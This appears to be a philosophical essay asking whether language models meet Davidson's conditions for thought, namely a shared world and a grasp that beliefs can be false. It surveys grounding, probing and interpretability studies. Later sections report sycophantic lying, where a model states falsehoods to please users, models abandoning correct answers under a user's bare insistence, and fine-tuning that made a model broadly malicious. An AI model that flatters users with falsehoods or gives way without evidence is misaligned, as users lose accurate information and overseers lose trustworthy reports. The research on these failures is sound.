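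The aspect problem is harder because the toad's prey is small, dark, a fly and food, and the toad's evolutionary history does not clearly favour one of these descriptions. Many philosophers therefore also consider how a creature uses a state. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2024 with the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Chalmers describes, they used a second network to break down the model's activity into millions of separate features. One feature became active when the model received text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

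But other bridges can activate the feature too. It may stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfire, or it may stand for bridges of a certain kind. The same difficulty arises with the child who says "dog" when she sees a fox. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar doubt about a unit that responds most strongly to an image that looks to us like a dog's snout. We call it a snout, but something about the system would have to make that the right description. Verheggen makes the general point that a mental item's meaning is not evident from the item itself. Looking inside a system gives us more evidence, but we still have to ask what the things we find there stand for.

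Chalmers reports that few philosophers now expect a state's content to be settled by its causes alone or by how a system uses it alone. Many combine the two, and he acknowledges that theories based on use often leave the content partly open. A defender of animal thought can accept this, since the dog's belief about the oak may be definite enough to explain the barking without being as definite as ours. Davidson tolerated some looseness too, but only the harmless kind, as when the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Leaving open whether a word covers foxes is not harmless in that way. But if Ludwig is right about Robin and Friday, conversation also leaves content open, and Davidson cannot reject the other answers merely because they are incomplete.

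Davidson could still object that none of these theories requires the creature to tell for itself whether it is right or wrong. On a theory based on what a state is for, a toad can be wrong when it snaps at something small and dark that isn't food, but it need not know that it was wrong. Anyone who uses these theories to explain belief must therefore accept that a creature can believe something false without having any idea that beliefs can be false. Most people would say this of Malcolm's dog, which barks up the wrong tree.

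## Can a world known only through words be a shared world?

Malcolm's dog and the people watching it are clearly responding to the same oak, even if the dog is wrong about where the cat went. It is less clear that a text-only model and the people who use it are responding to the same things. Suppose a woman types that her dog has stopped eating, and the model suggests having his teeth checked. She is talking about an animal in her kitchen, but the model has received only a string of tokens. The model could meet Davidson's conditions if dogs are nevertheless a common cause of her words and its own. If the only cause they share is text, it fails the common-cause condition for nearly everything people talk about.

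### Tokens, beliefs and dogs

The nearest cause of the model's reply is the message it received. The woman's belief that her dog is off his food caused the message, and the dog caused the belief. The model's weights have a similar history. They come from text that people wrote because of their beliefs about dogs, and many of those people had met dogs. So the distance problem arises here with a longer chain of causes, and the model's word "dog" could be about strings of tokens, writers' beliefs or dogs.

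In the yard, the nearest cause that the adult and the child shared was the terrier. For the woman and the model, it is the message. Applied strictly, the rule that a word is about the nearest shared cause implies that the model's word is about text, much as a shared photograph made "fox" a word about pictures.

People can think about the animal in a photograph or a letter, rather than about the photograph or letter itself, because they have met animals elsewhere. A text-only model has not, so its defender needs another reason to say that its thoughts are about animals rather than text.

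The best reason is that dogs explain the pattern in the text. Someone in Lima and someone in Oslo, who have never read each other, both write that dogs bark and chase cats. One writes "perro" and the other "hund", but their sentences agree because both writers have met dogs. The lines from millions of writers therefore meet at dogs, much as the adult's and the child's lines met at the terrier.

But writers also agree that unicorns have one horn, and no unicorn caused them to. They learned it from each other. Writers can share a mistake, too. For much of the twentieth century, people wrote that dogs see only in black and white, although dogs can see blue and yellow. A model trained only on text from before the correction would have learned the mistake. We can tell what in the text comes from dogs and what writers made up, because we can look at dogs. The text does include statements that unicorns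 are mythical, but people wrote those as well.

Text is more helpful with the aspect problem, at least at first. The child's early uses of "dog" left open whether she meant dogs, animals or brown things. Writers rule out many of these possibilities by mentioning black dogs, or by calling a cat an animal but not a dog. A model that has learned these contrasts will not use "dog" as we use "animal". However, Verheggen's point about "table" and "piece of furniture" applies here too. Contrasts with other words fix the meaning of "dog" only if those other words already have definite meanings, so the aspect problem now concerns the whole vocabulary at once.

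### The same text on two planets

A planet with Davidson's lookalike cogs instead of dogs could have exactly the same texts as ours, so text alone leaves open which animal it describes. If developers on both planets start from the same random weights and train in the same way, their finished models must be identical, because each adjustment depends only on the current weights and the text.

Inspecting or questioning the models could not then reveal whether their word "dog" is about dogs or cogs. Any difference lies in which of the two the writers had encountered.

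Each model's word may still be about something. A woman who has lived all her life on an island without dogs might know about them only from novels and an old veterinary manual. Her counterpart on the other planet has read the same books, and neither woman could tell a dog from a cog. If each wanted to own the animal she had read about, we would still say that the first wanted a dog and the second wanted a cog.

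Putnam made a similar point about elms and beeches. He couldn't tell them apart, and he knew much the same things about each. His word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because he used the words as other people did, and some of those people could tell the trees apart. Likewise, someone who had only heard of dogs and cogs could still talk about each of them.

So it is no special objection to the model that nothing inside it determines what its word is about. The difficulty comes when we repeat the example with other words, replacing cats as well as dogs, and then trees and rivers. With the woman on the island, we eventually reach things she has dealt with herself, such as the stones on the beach and the people who taught her to read, but with the text-only model, the only such thing we reach is text. If everything the writers wrote about had been different but the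 text had been the same, the model and its dealings with the world would have been the same too.

### Learning about Rome from books

People think about many things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, and what we know of him comes mostly from writing, and partly from coins and ruins. The nearest star after the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is too faint to see without a telescope, so most people who know of it learned about it from others. Two people can still argue about Caesar or the star, and so share a subject that neither has perceived.

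According to Lederman and Mahowald, Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to models. They suggest that whether a model's text refers to Shakespeare depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community, whose use of his name goes back to him.

What a person learns from testimony depends on her experience of the world. A pupil who reads that Caesar crossed the Rubicon has waded through streams and seen people defy orders. She can also ask her teacher how anyone knows that he crossed it, and the teacher may show her a Roman coin that they can both examine. Caesar becomes part of a world she already shares with the teacher. Verheggen would treat the case this way, since she requires triangulation for only some of a speaker's words. The case doesn't support the idea that someone could learn everything by testimony.

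### Colour without sight

Research at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind, who have never seen colour, understood as sighted people do that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and understood why (US National Eye Institute, 2021). This counts against the view, usually attributed to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would have no real understanding of colour.

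Many blind people share sighted people's associations, such as red with hot and blue with cold. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found these associations in the statistics of how people use words, which is probably where blind people get them. Language does not always convey the full strength of an association. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

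Other findings show clearer gaps between blind and sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Even when people make the same judgements, they may reach them differently. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, when people compared colour words in a brain scanner, activity in visual areas for sighted people, and in language-related areas for blind people, reflected how similar the colours were.

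So a great deal about colour can reach someone through words alone. But a blind woman has held, smelled and eaten bananas with other people. When a sighted friend tells her that the banana they are both touching is yellow, the friend is adding a fact about an object they already share. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, is a more extreme example. In 1887 her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, so both of them were responding to the same water. A text-only model has never perceived any object together with someone else, so it has no shared object to which words could add.

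### What models learn about the senses from text

Researchers have studied how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text, and some of the first work was on colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) recounts that researchers found text-only models encode some of the geometry of CIELAB, a standard colour map on which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found a similar partial match between the text-only model BERT's representations of concrete words and those of a system trained on images. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that they could estimate a place's location from a language model's internal activity when it processed the place's name.

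More recent studies compare models with people in greater detail. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that people had used. For "flower", a model rated how emotionally arousing the word is and how much people experience flowers through smell and through hand actions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they did not find this gap.

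| What the scales measured | GPT-3.5 and PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 and Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size and other qualities not tied to one sense | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Experience through the senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Experience through bodily action | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The models trained on images improved most on scales that people's ratings link with vision. Xu and colleagues call this part of their analysis a pilot, because the companies disclose little about training and the models may differ in much more than whether they were trained on images. GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and bodily scales, and Gemini had none, although it was trained on images.

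Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a fairer comparison by including models built by adding vision to an existing text-only model. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. One question was whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People answered 86 per cent correctly and the best model 69 per cent. In four pairs, the version with vision scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher than its text-only original. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but that would not change the small gain from vision within these pairs.

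*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) also used pairs, comparing text-only Llama models with versions trained further on images. It gave both versions only text and found that those trained on images rated the concreteness of words more like people do. Training on images therefore helps with some judgements, but the studies that compare matched models do not suggest that it transforms what a model has learned from text.

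Colour remains the most closely studied case. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five text-only models and one also trained on images. They gave the models descriptions such as "dark green" and measured whether colours that look alike to people had similar representations in each layer. On their measure, 1 is a perfect match and unrelated representations score close to 0. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. On the full set of English descriptions, those containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored three to four times as high as those without one, such as "dull teal".

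The models' representations of colours described in different languages matched each other much better, with average scores of 0.60 to 0.71 in the text-only models before the first layer of processing. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned a structure common to how languages describe colours, and only weakly the structure of colour as people see it. They also warn against treating the scores as absolute measures. Despite the weak match with human colour perception, a simple classifier using one layer of a text-only model could distinguish warm colours from cool ones 96.7 per cent of the time.

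A model can also have the information without using it as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and word association, and compared the pattern for each noun with the pattern in people's answers. The best model's patterns correlated with people's at 0.37, whereas they estimated a correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. When they asked for ratings on set scales, such as how strongly a noun relates to emotion, the best model reached 0.76. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which accept images, so access to pictures had not given them a human pattern of associations.

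The match with people can also improve a great deal without any new contact with the world. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how people experience things through their senses and movements. The model's ratings then grouped words much more as people's ratings did, with the correlation rising from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.58. The training gave the model more reports, in the form of numbers, from people who had smelled and touched things, but no smell or touch of its own.

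### Matching the world and being in touch with it

A match in structure is therefore different from causal contact, and separating the two makes the debate over meaning in language models easier to follow. Bender and Koller's case against the models is about contact. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to reply in place of one of them. It does well with small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

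Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears because they have learned from vastly more text than two islanders could exchange. So the octopus's failure no longer predicts well what a text-only system will do. Bender and Koller can still say that good advice doesn't connect the octopus with bears. *Language writ large* similarly holds that language models completely lack the sensorimotor capacity that connects people's words with things, and that some of their apparent understanding may come from constraints within language itself.

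In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to each other (buying a car entails buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns what expressions are about.

- Language models have no semantics of either kind. Søgaard attributes this view to Searle and to Bender and Koller.
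- They have inferential semantics only, as Piantadosi and Hill argue.
- They also refer to things, because their internal structure matches the structure of what the words are about. Søgaard defended this view in earlier work.
- They refer because they belong to the right chains of communication, as Koch argues.
- They can refer only after people have trained them through feedback. Søgaard attributes this view to Patrick Butlin and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

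Søgaard has a good argument that models have at least inferential semantics. They are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest, and predicting it well requires some grasp of how things are related. His case for reference begins with translation. Researchers can train separate models on two languages and align their representations well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without giving the program any translated words. Similar alignment works between language models and systems trained on images, with a little supervision.

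In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell that a match in structure is too easy to find. We can define relations among the members of any large enough collection to produce whatever structure we like. If all we know about three things is that they stand in an order, any three coins will match them. Søgaard replies that the relations inside a language model can't be chosen freely in this way, because there is a fixed measure of how close two representations are and the relations have to be ones we recognise. He is right that the alignments are real discoveries, since researchers could have looked for them and failed to find them.

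But a structure can match more than one thing, even when a match is hard to achieve. Suppose a builder uses the same plan for two housing estates, one in Leeds and one in Bristol. A street map of either fits both perfectly. It is a map of the Leeds estate if the surveyor drew it by walking round Leeds. In the same way, our language model would match a system trained on photographs of cogs just as well as one trained on photographs of dogs. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself. He claims evidence only for weak reference, but the distance problem is about strong reference.

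Contact alone is not enough either. Søgaard imagines two models trained on the same text, both of which complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has connected doors with slamming, the other with Benny. Both have the same causal links to the writers, but only the first has learned anything useful about doors. He therefore proposes a sixth position that combines structure with contact, and suggests that structure matters more for colour words and chains of communication matter more for names.

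In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that a system's states need the right causal history to refer to things, including a history of selection that gives them the function of tracking the world. A camera or a body, they argue, is neither necessary for reference nor enough to guarantee it. They think feedback training can provide the history of selection, because raters favour true answers.

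Søgaard objects that a model might do so well in feedback training that none of its weights needed to change. The files from before and after feedback would then be identical, yet on this view only the later one would refer to anything. If people copied both files thousands of times, some copies would have understanding and others would have none, which he finds absurd. The example makes the view look strange but doesn't refute it, because anyone who accepts semantic externalism already accepts that identical systems can differ in what their words are about, as the models on the two planets do. A perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history.

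None of these accounts of reference includes the shared response to an object that Davidson requires. If Søgaard is right, a text-only model's word can be about dogs because the model's structure fits them and its training text came from people who had met them. But the model would still never have responded to a dog alongside anyone else.

### What experiments could settle

Experiments could measure much more precisely how much structure text supplies. Researchers could train two models from scratch on the same text and give one of them images from the start. They could also connect a camera to a finished text-only model, leave its language weights alone and count how many labelled pictures the model needed before it could correctly name kinds of things that none of those pictures showed. If a few dozen were enough, the text had already supplied nearly all the structure. Patel and Pavlick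 (2022) tried something similar on a small scale. They used a grid made of text characters to show models what "left" meant, and the largest version of GPT-3 could then often apply "right" correctly.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggests that if the representations of text-only and grounded models do not differ measurably, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This standard is reasonable for her purpose of deciding whether language models can help explain the human mind. But it cannot determine what a word is about, because the models on the two planets would give the same result on every test. To find out which animal their words are about, if any, we would have to investigate where the text came from.

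People who had met dogs wrote the text that a text-only language model learns from, and the model has only that text. Davidson's defenders and critics can agree on this and still disagree about whether such an indirect link to other people's triangulation is enough for a thinker. No experiment on the model can settle that disagreement, because it depends on why a thinker needs a shared world. Davidson's reason was that the object can show either speaker to be wrong. A woman who thinks her dog has bad teeth can take him to the vet and find that nothing is wrong with them. The model can get this information only if she types it, and if she types something false, it has no dog to check. By that reasoning, a text-only model does not share our world with us, although its words may well be about it.

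## Do language models grasp that a belief can be false?

Suppose a model with a camera checks a dog's teeth, tells the owner that a molar is cracked, and books an extraction. A sharper photograph then shows that the tooth is whole, and the model can change its answer. Davidson required a thinker to distinguish how things are from how it takes them to be, so he would ask whether the model has recognised a mistake or only replaced one answer with another. A system could fail to make this distinction no matter how much of the world it shares with us.

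### What recognising a mistake involves

A vet who had made the same mistake would not only change her answer but also cancel the extraction, since the crack was her only reason for booking it. She could also explain what she had thought, perhaps that a shadow was a crack, without still believing it. The new photograph would have changed her mind, but the owner's insistence alone would not have. A model that did all of this would behave like someone who knows that her beliefs can be false.

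Researchers might find that such a model keeps separate records of how the tooth is and how the model had taken it to be, and that it uses them for different purposes. A single record that changes with the photograph would not be enough, because even a thermostat has a state that changes with the temperature.

A model's saying "I was wrong" is much weaker evidence. People often write those words, so a model trained to continue human text will produce them where people would. Raters may also reward an apology whether or not the model has recognised a mistake. Training can also change how a model reacts to criticism. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes small models trained on reactions that expressed either low or high competence. When told they were wrong, the models trained on low-competence reactions stopped 8 to 9 percentage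 points more often.

### Telling belief from fact

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10 per cent. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou says the model will instead explain that the figure is a myth.

Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief (Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards could tell whether a statement was true or false about 91 per cent of the time. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge that a user held a belief if the belief was false than if it was true. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes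 that…", their accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

If these models could not tell belief from fact, they should have had as much trouble with Mary as with the user. A better explanation is that they treat a user's false statement as something to correct. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* on ten open models, the newest from 2026. They asked questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes, and varied the verb. With "believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

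Nguyen and Salim then told the models that their job was not to check facts. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had scored 97 per cent on false beliefs without this instruction, whereas the newer but smaller Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 35 to 87 per cent. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from misunderstanding the question. But the correct answers are weak evidence of understanding, because a model can answer yes just by matching the question to the statement it repeats. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 17 per cent of the answers relied on this repetition.

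Stories about people who miss an event are harder to solve by copying. In one set of such stories, people answered 83 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). Early language models did worse than people, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) recounts that small changes to a story could make them fail. Some later models do better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) includes false-belief tasks from a study of whether models can change others' beliefs by planning and acting. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and people about 55 per cent.

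These tests all concern other people's mistakes. A model could do well on them without any idea that it can be wrong itself, as could the apes that expected a man to search the wrong haystack. So the results bear only indirectly on Davidson's fourth condition, a thinker's own grasp of error.

### Anna's blue cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's belief separate from the facts. They gave open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models usually answered "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup.

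Steele and colleagues then copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one passage to another. One part held the colour, and replacing it changed the answer similarly for both kinds of question. Another part, active at the end of the question, selected between Anna's belief and reality. When they copied this part from a passage about a different object, the model always switched between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it to be, and never gave the other object's colour. When they removed the part that selects belief in OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy about characters' beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero.

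The models could also work out what a character believed. If Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but did not see Ben paint it red, the models answered that Carol thought it was blue. Changing which painter Carol had seen changed the answer about 99 per cent of the time.

This is part of what a grasp of error would require, because the models keep two versions of the same situation and use the right one for each question. But in the passages about belief and reality, the text specifies which version is real, so the model does not have to find out, and neither version began as the model's own view. Steele and colleagues also report the same mechanism for fiction and for what might have happened. The mechanism may therefore only track which context a statement belongs to, linking "blue" to Anna much as it links a detective to a novel.

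### What a model takes to be true

To study a model's own mistakes, researchers first need to know which statements it treats as true. They often use a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement given to the model is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. An internal state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

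- *Accuracy.* The state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It treats logically related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity.* It works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on it when producing answers.

The first two standards, accuracy and coherence, resemble the demands of Davidson's principle of charity. Early probes were accurate but not coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one method that was over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once the set included sentences with "not".

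Later research helps explain this failure. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on sentences without "not" got negated sentences backwards in a model's early layers but sorted them well in the middle layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries also got negated statements backwards in two models that had only been pretrained, OLMo 2 and Apertus. These probes seem to have detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the "not". Other probes could read the truth of every negated statement from the same models, but the models made poor use of that information in their answers. Both problems had largely disappeared after the models were trained on sample answers, so this training seems to have improved coherence and use.

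Davidson did not require a thinker's beliefs to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' degrees of belief were rarely exactly consistent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so.

Evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth in the same way across different kinds of statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common probes did not transfer reliably between kinds of statement. They also found a third internal signal for statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model can tell, such as one about an invented city. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes worked across most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please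 the user. Probes trained on all the kinds together worked well.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) used probes to separate what a model says from what it represents as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, to speak as historical figures. Speaking as Darwin, for example, it might say that light travels through an invisible "aether". On the probes' scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For falsehoods the historical figure would have believed, the role-play training raised scores by only 0.05. Training the same model on harmful examples, which made it more broadly malicious, raised the scores of some falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

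So a model can output a statement without representing it as true. But recognising a mistake requires a different distinction, between what the model represents as true and what is true. A probe that reads a single state cannot show whether the model makes this distinction. Such a probe's findings still matter for the fourth condition, because a model cannot be mistaken unless it takes something to be true.

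It is also unclear what probes detect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that in most of the standard test sets, the wording of statements alone hardly reveals whether they are true, so the probes are not just picking up particular words. But they might be detecting what most people accept, or what a text is likely to say, since both usually coincide with the truth for well-known facts. Researchers could separate truth from both by asking the model about an object nobody has written about.

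### Acting on a belief

If models have beliefs, those beliefs should guide what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment had turned out. For each case, they answered 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions.

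Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, testing the patient makes sense above the same threshold. A model with a settled degree of belief should therefore take the bet and order the test in the same cases, if it follows the instructions.

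Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer one number for each case, then used those numbers to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, comparisons between cases came out in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, was much less predictable, and its threshold changed depending on whether the question was about a bet or how bad an error would be. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full method.

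Acting on probabilities does not by itself show a grasp of error. A model that puts the risk of kidney disease at 15 per cent and still recommends a test is allowing for the possibility that the patient is ill. But a garden sprinkler could use a rain forecast in the same way, staying off when rain is 60 per cent likely, without any idea that forecasts can be wrong. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results strongly support those who attribute beliefs wherever this predicts behaviour well, but they leave open whether the models meet Davidson's fourth condition.

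### Monitoring its own beliefs

The most direct evidence about a model's view of its own beliefs comes from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. For example, they told the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then asked it what the capital is. They measured how often each answer could be read from the model's internal activity as it reasoned, with a positive score if "Paris" appeared more often and a negative score if "New York" did.

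These states affected what the models did. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer a model had not chosen, its final decision shifted towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of trials, depending on the model and task.

The researchers tested whether the models could monitor the states by showing each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3, according to how strongly one of the answers had appeared in its activity. Without explaining what the numbers meant, they then asked the model to label new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent.

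The models might have relied on clues in the wording, so Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues inserted activity encoding the false answer without changing the text. Gemma then gave the false answer the highest label 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent, so its labels depended at least partly on its internal state. Both models are now old, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Monitoring of this kind is relevant to the fourth condition because nobody can doubt their own belief without some access to it. But a model that can detect whether "New York" is strong or weak in its activity may still not grasp that the answer could be false. And the measure may reflect which answer the model is considering rather than which one it accepts.

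### Evidence or insistence

The same experiments show how easily a false statement can change a model's internal state. The table gives median scores for factual questions the models could answer correctly without interference.

| What the model read with the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
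| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning the false answer had a small effect, so the score doesn't just reflect which words the model has recently read. Stating the answer as fact had the largest effect, lowering the score by 0.80 in Gemma and 0.40 in Llama. Both models gave more weight to a reliable source than to Reddit, as a sensible person would, but the difference was only 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama.

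The models may have taken the false statement as a premise, even though they seem to have yielded to insistence. Similarly, a pupil whose exercise begins "The capital of France is New York" may answer as if that were true without believing it.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary disagreement. They presented a false claim as a model's own and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A version of Llama trained to play historical figures defended such claims 14 per cent of the time, and a version trained to be malicious did so 56 per cent of the time. Giving up a false claim is the right result, but the challenge included no explanation of why the claim was false. The role-playing model may have backed down because it had never represented the claims as true, or because it tends to back down whenever someone objects.

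An observer cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened. A model might also start agreeing with a user while its view of the facts stays the same. Ordinary truth probes fail on sycophantic lying, so even examining the model's internal states would require a probe trained on that kind of lying as well.

These studies are relevant to Davidson's third condition, that the object should settle a disagreement, but they do not test it, because the models had no object to inspect and could only weigh one statement against another. The same is true of Belief-R, a benchmark that tests whether models revise their own conclusions after reading new evidence. *MuSeToM* (2026) contrasts Belief-R with tests about other people's beliefs. Newer models may be harder to sway than Llama and Gemma. The leading models of 2026 almost always refused unsafe shortcuts in Wu and colleagues' teamwork tests,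 but that is different from keeping to a belief about a fact.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards do not fill this gap, because they apply to a model's beliefs at one time and do not cover how those beliefs should change during a conversation. To recognise a mistake, a model has to connect what it believed earlier with what it believes now.

### A dispute that a count can settle

A more decisive test would give the user and the model something that both can inspect. Suppose a vet's practice keeps a list of its registered dogs. The model counts 212 dogs and orders 212 collar tags. The user says there are 214. She gives no reason, but she is certain and insists when the model disagrees. They then run a program that counts the entries, and both see that the result is 212. Nobody has written about this list, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting what most people accept.

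Researchers would record the agent's answer and its internal state before the user objects, after she insists and after the count. The probe would have to work on sycophantic answers too. The possible results would mean different things:

- If the agent says 214 when she insists, but its internal state still favours 212, it is only agreeing with her.
- If both its answer and its internal state move to 214 before the count, her insistence has changed its view.
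- If neither moves, the agent may be waiting for evidence, or it may just be stubborn.

To tell patience from stubbornness, researchers would also need runs in which the user is right. They could give the agent an outdated copy of the list, so that it counts 212 when the current list has 214. An agent that bases its view on the list should resist the user's insistence in both versions and change its view only when the count contradicts it. In a third version, the program could count the wrong list. An agent that responds to evidence should notice this and keep its view.

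The runs in which the agent is wrong would also test whether it understands its own error. After the count, it should order two more tags without being asked, because the first order depended on the mistake. It should also be able to say that it had thought there were 212 dogs because it had used an old copy. It could get some of these answers by rereading the conversation, so researchers should compare these runs with ones in which a different agent made the first count. They could also look for a part of the model's activity that selects between what it had thought and what is true, as Steele and colleagues did for Anna and the cup. If removing that part left the agent able to report the correct number but unable to identify or repair its mistake, this would be good evidence that the model had been using the distinction Davidson required.

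A text-only model could take a simpler version of the test, using a list the user pastes into the conversation. This would show whether the model can recognise a mistake about text, but not whether it has any contact with the dogs listed.
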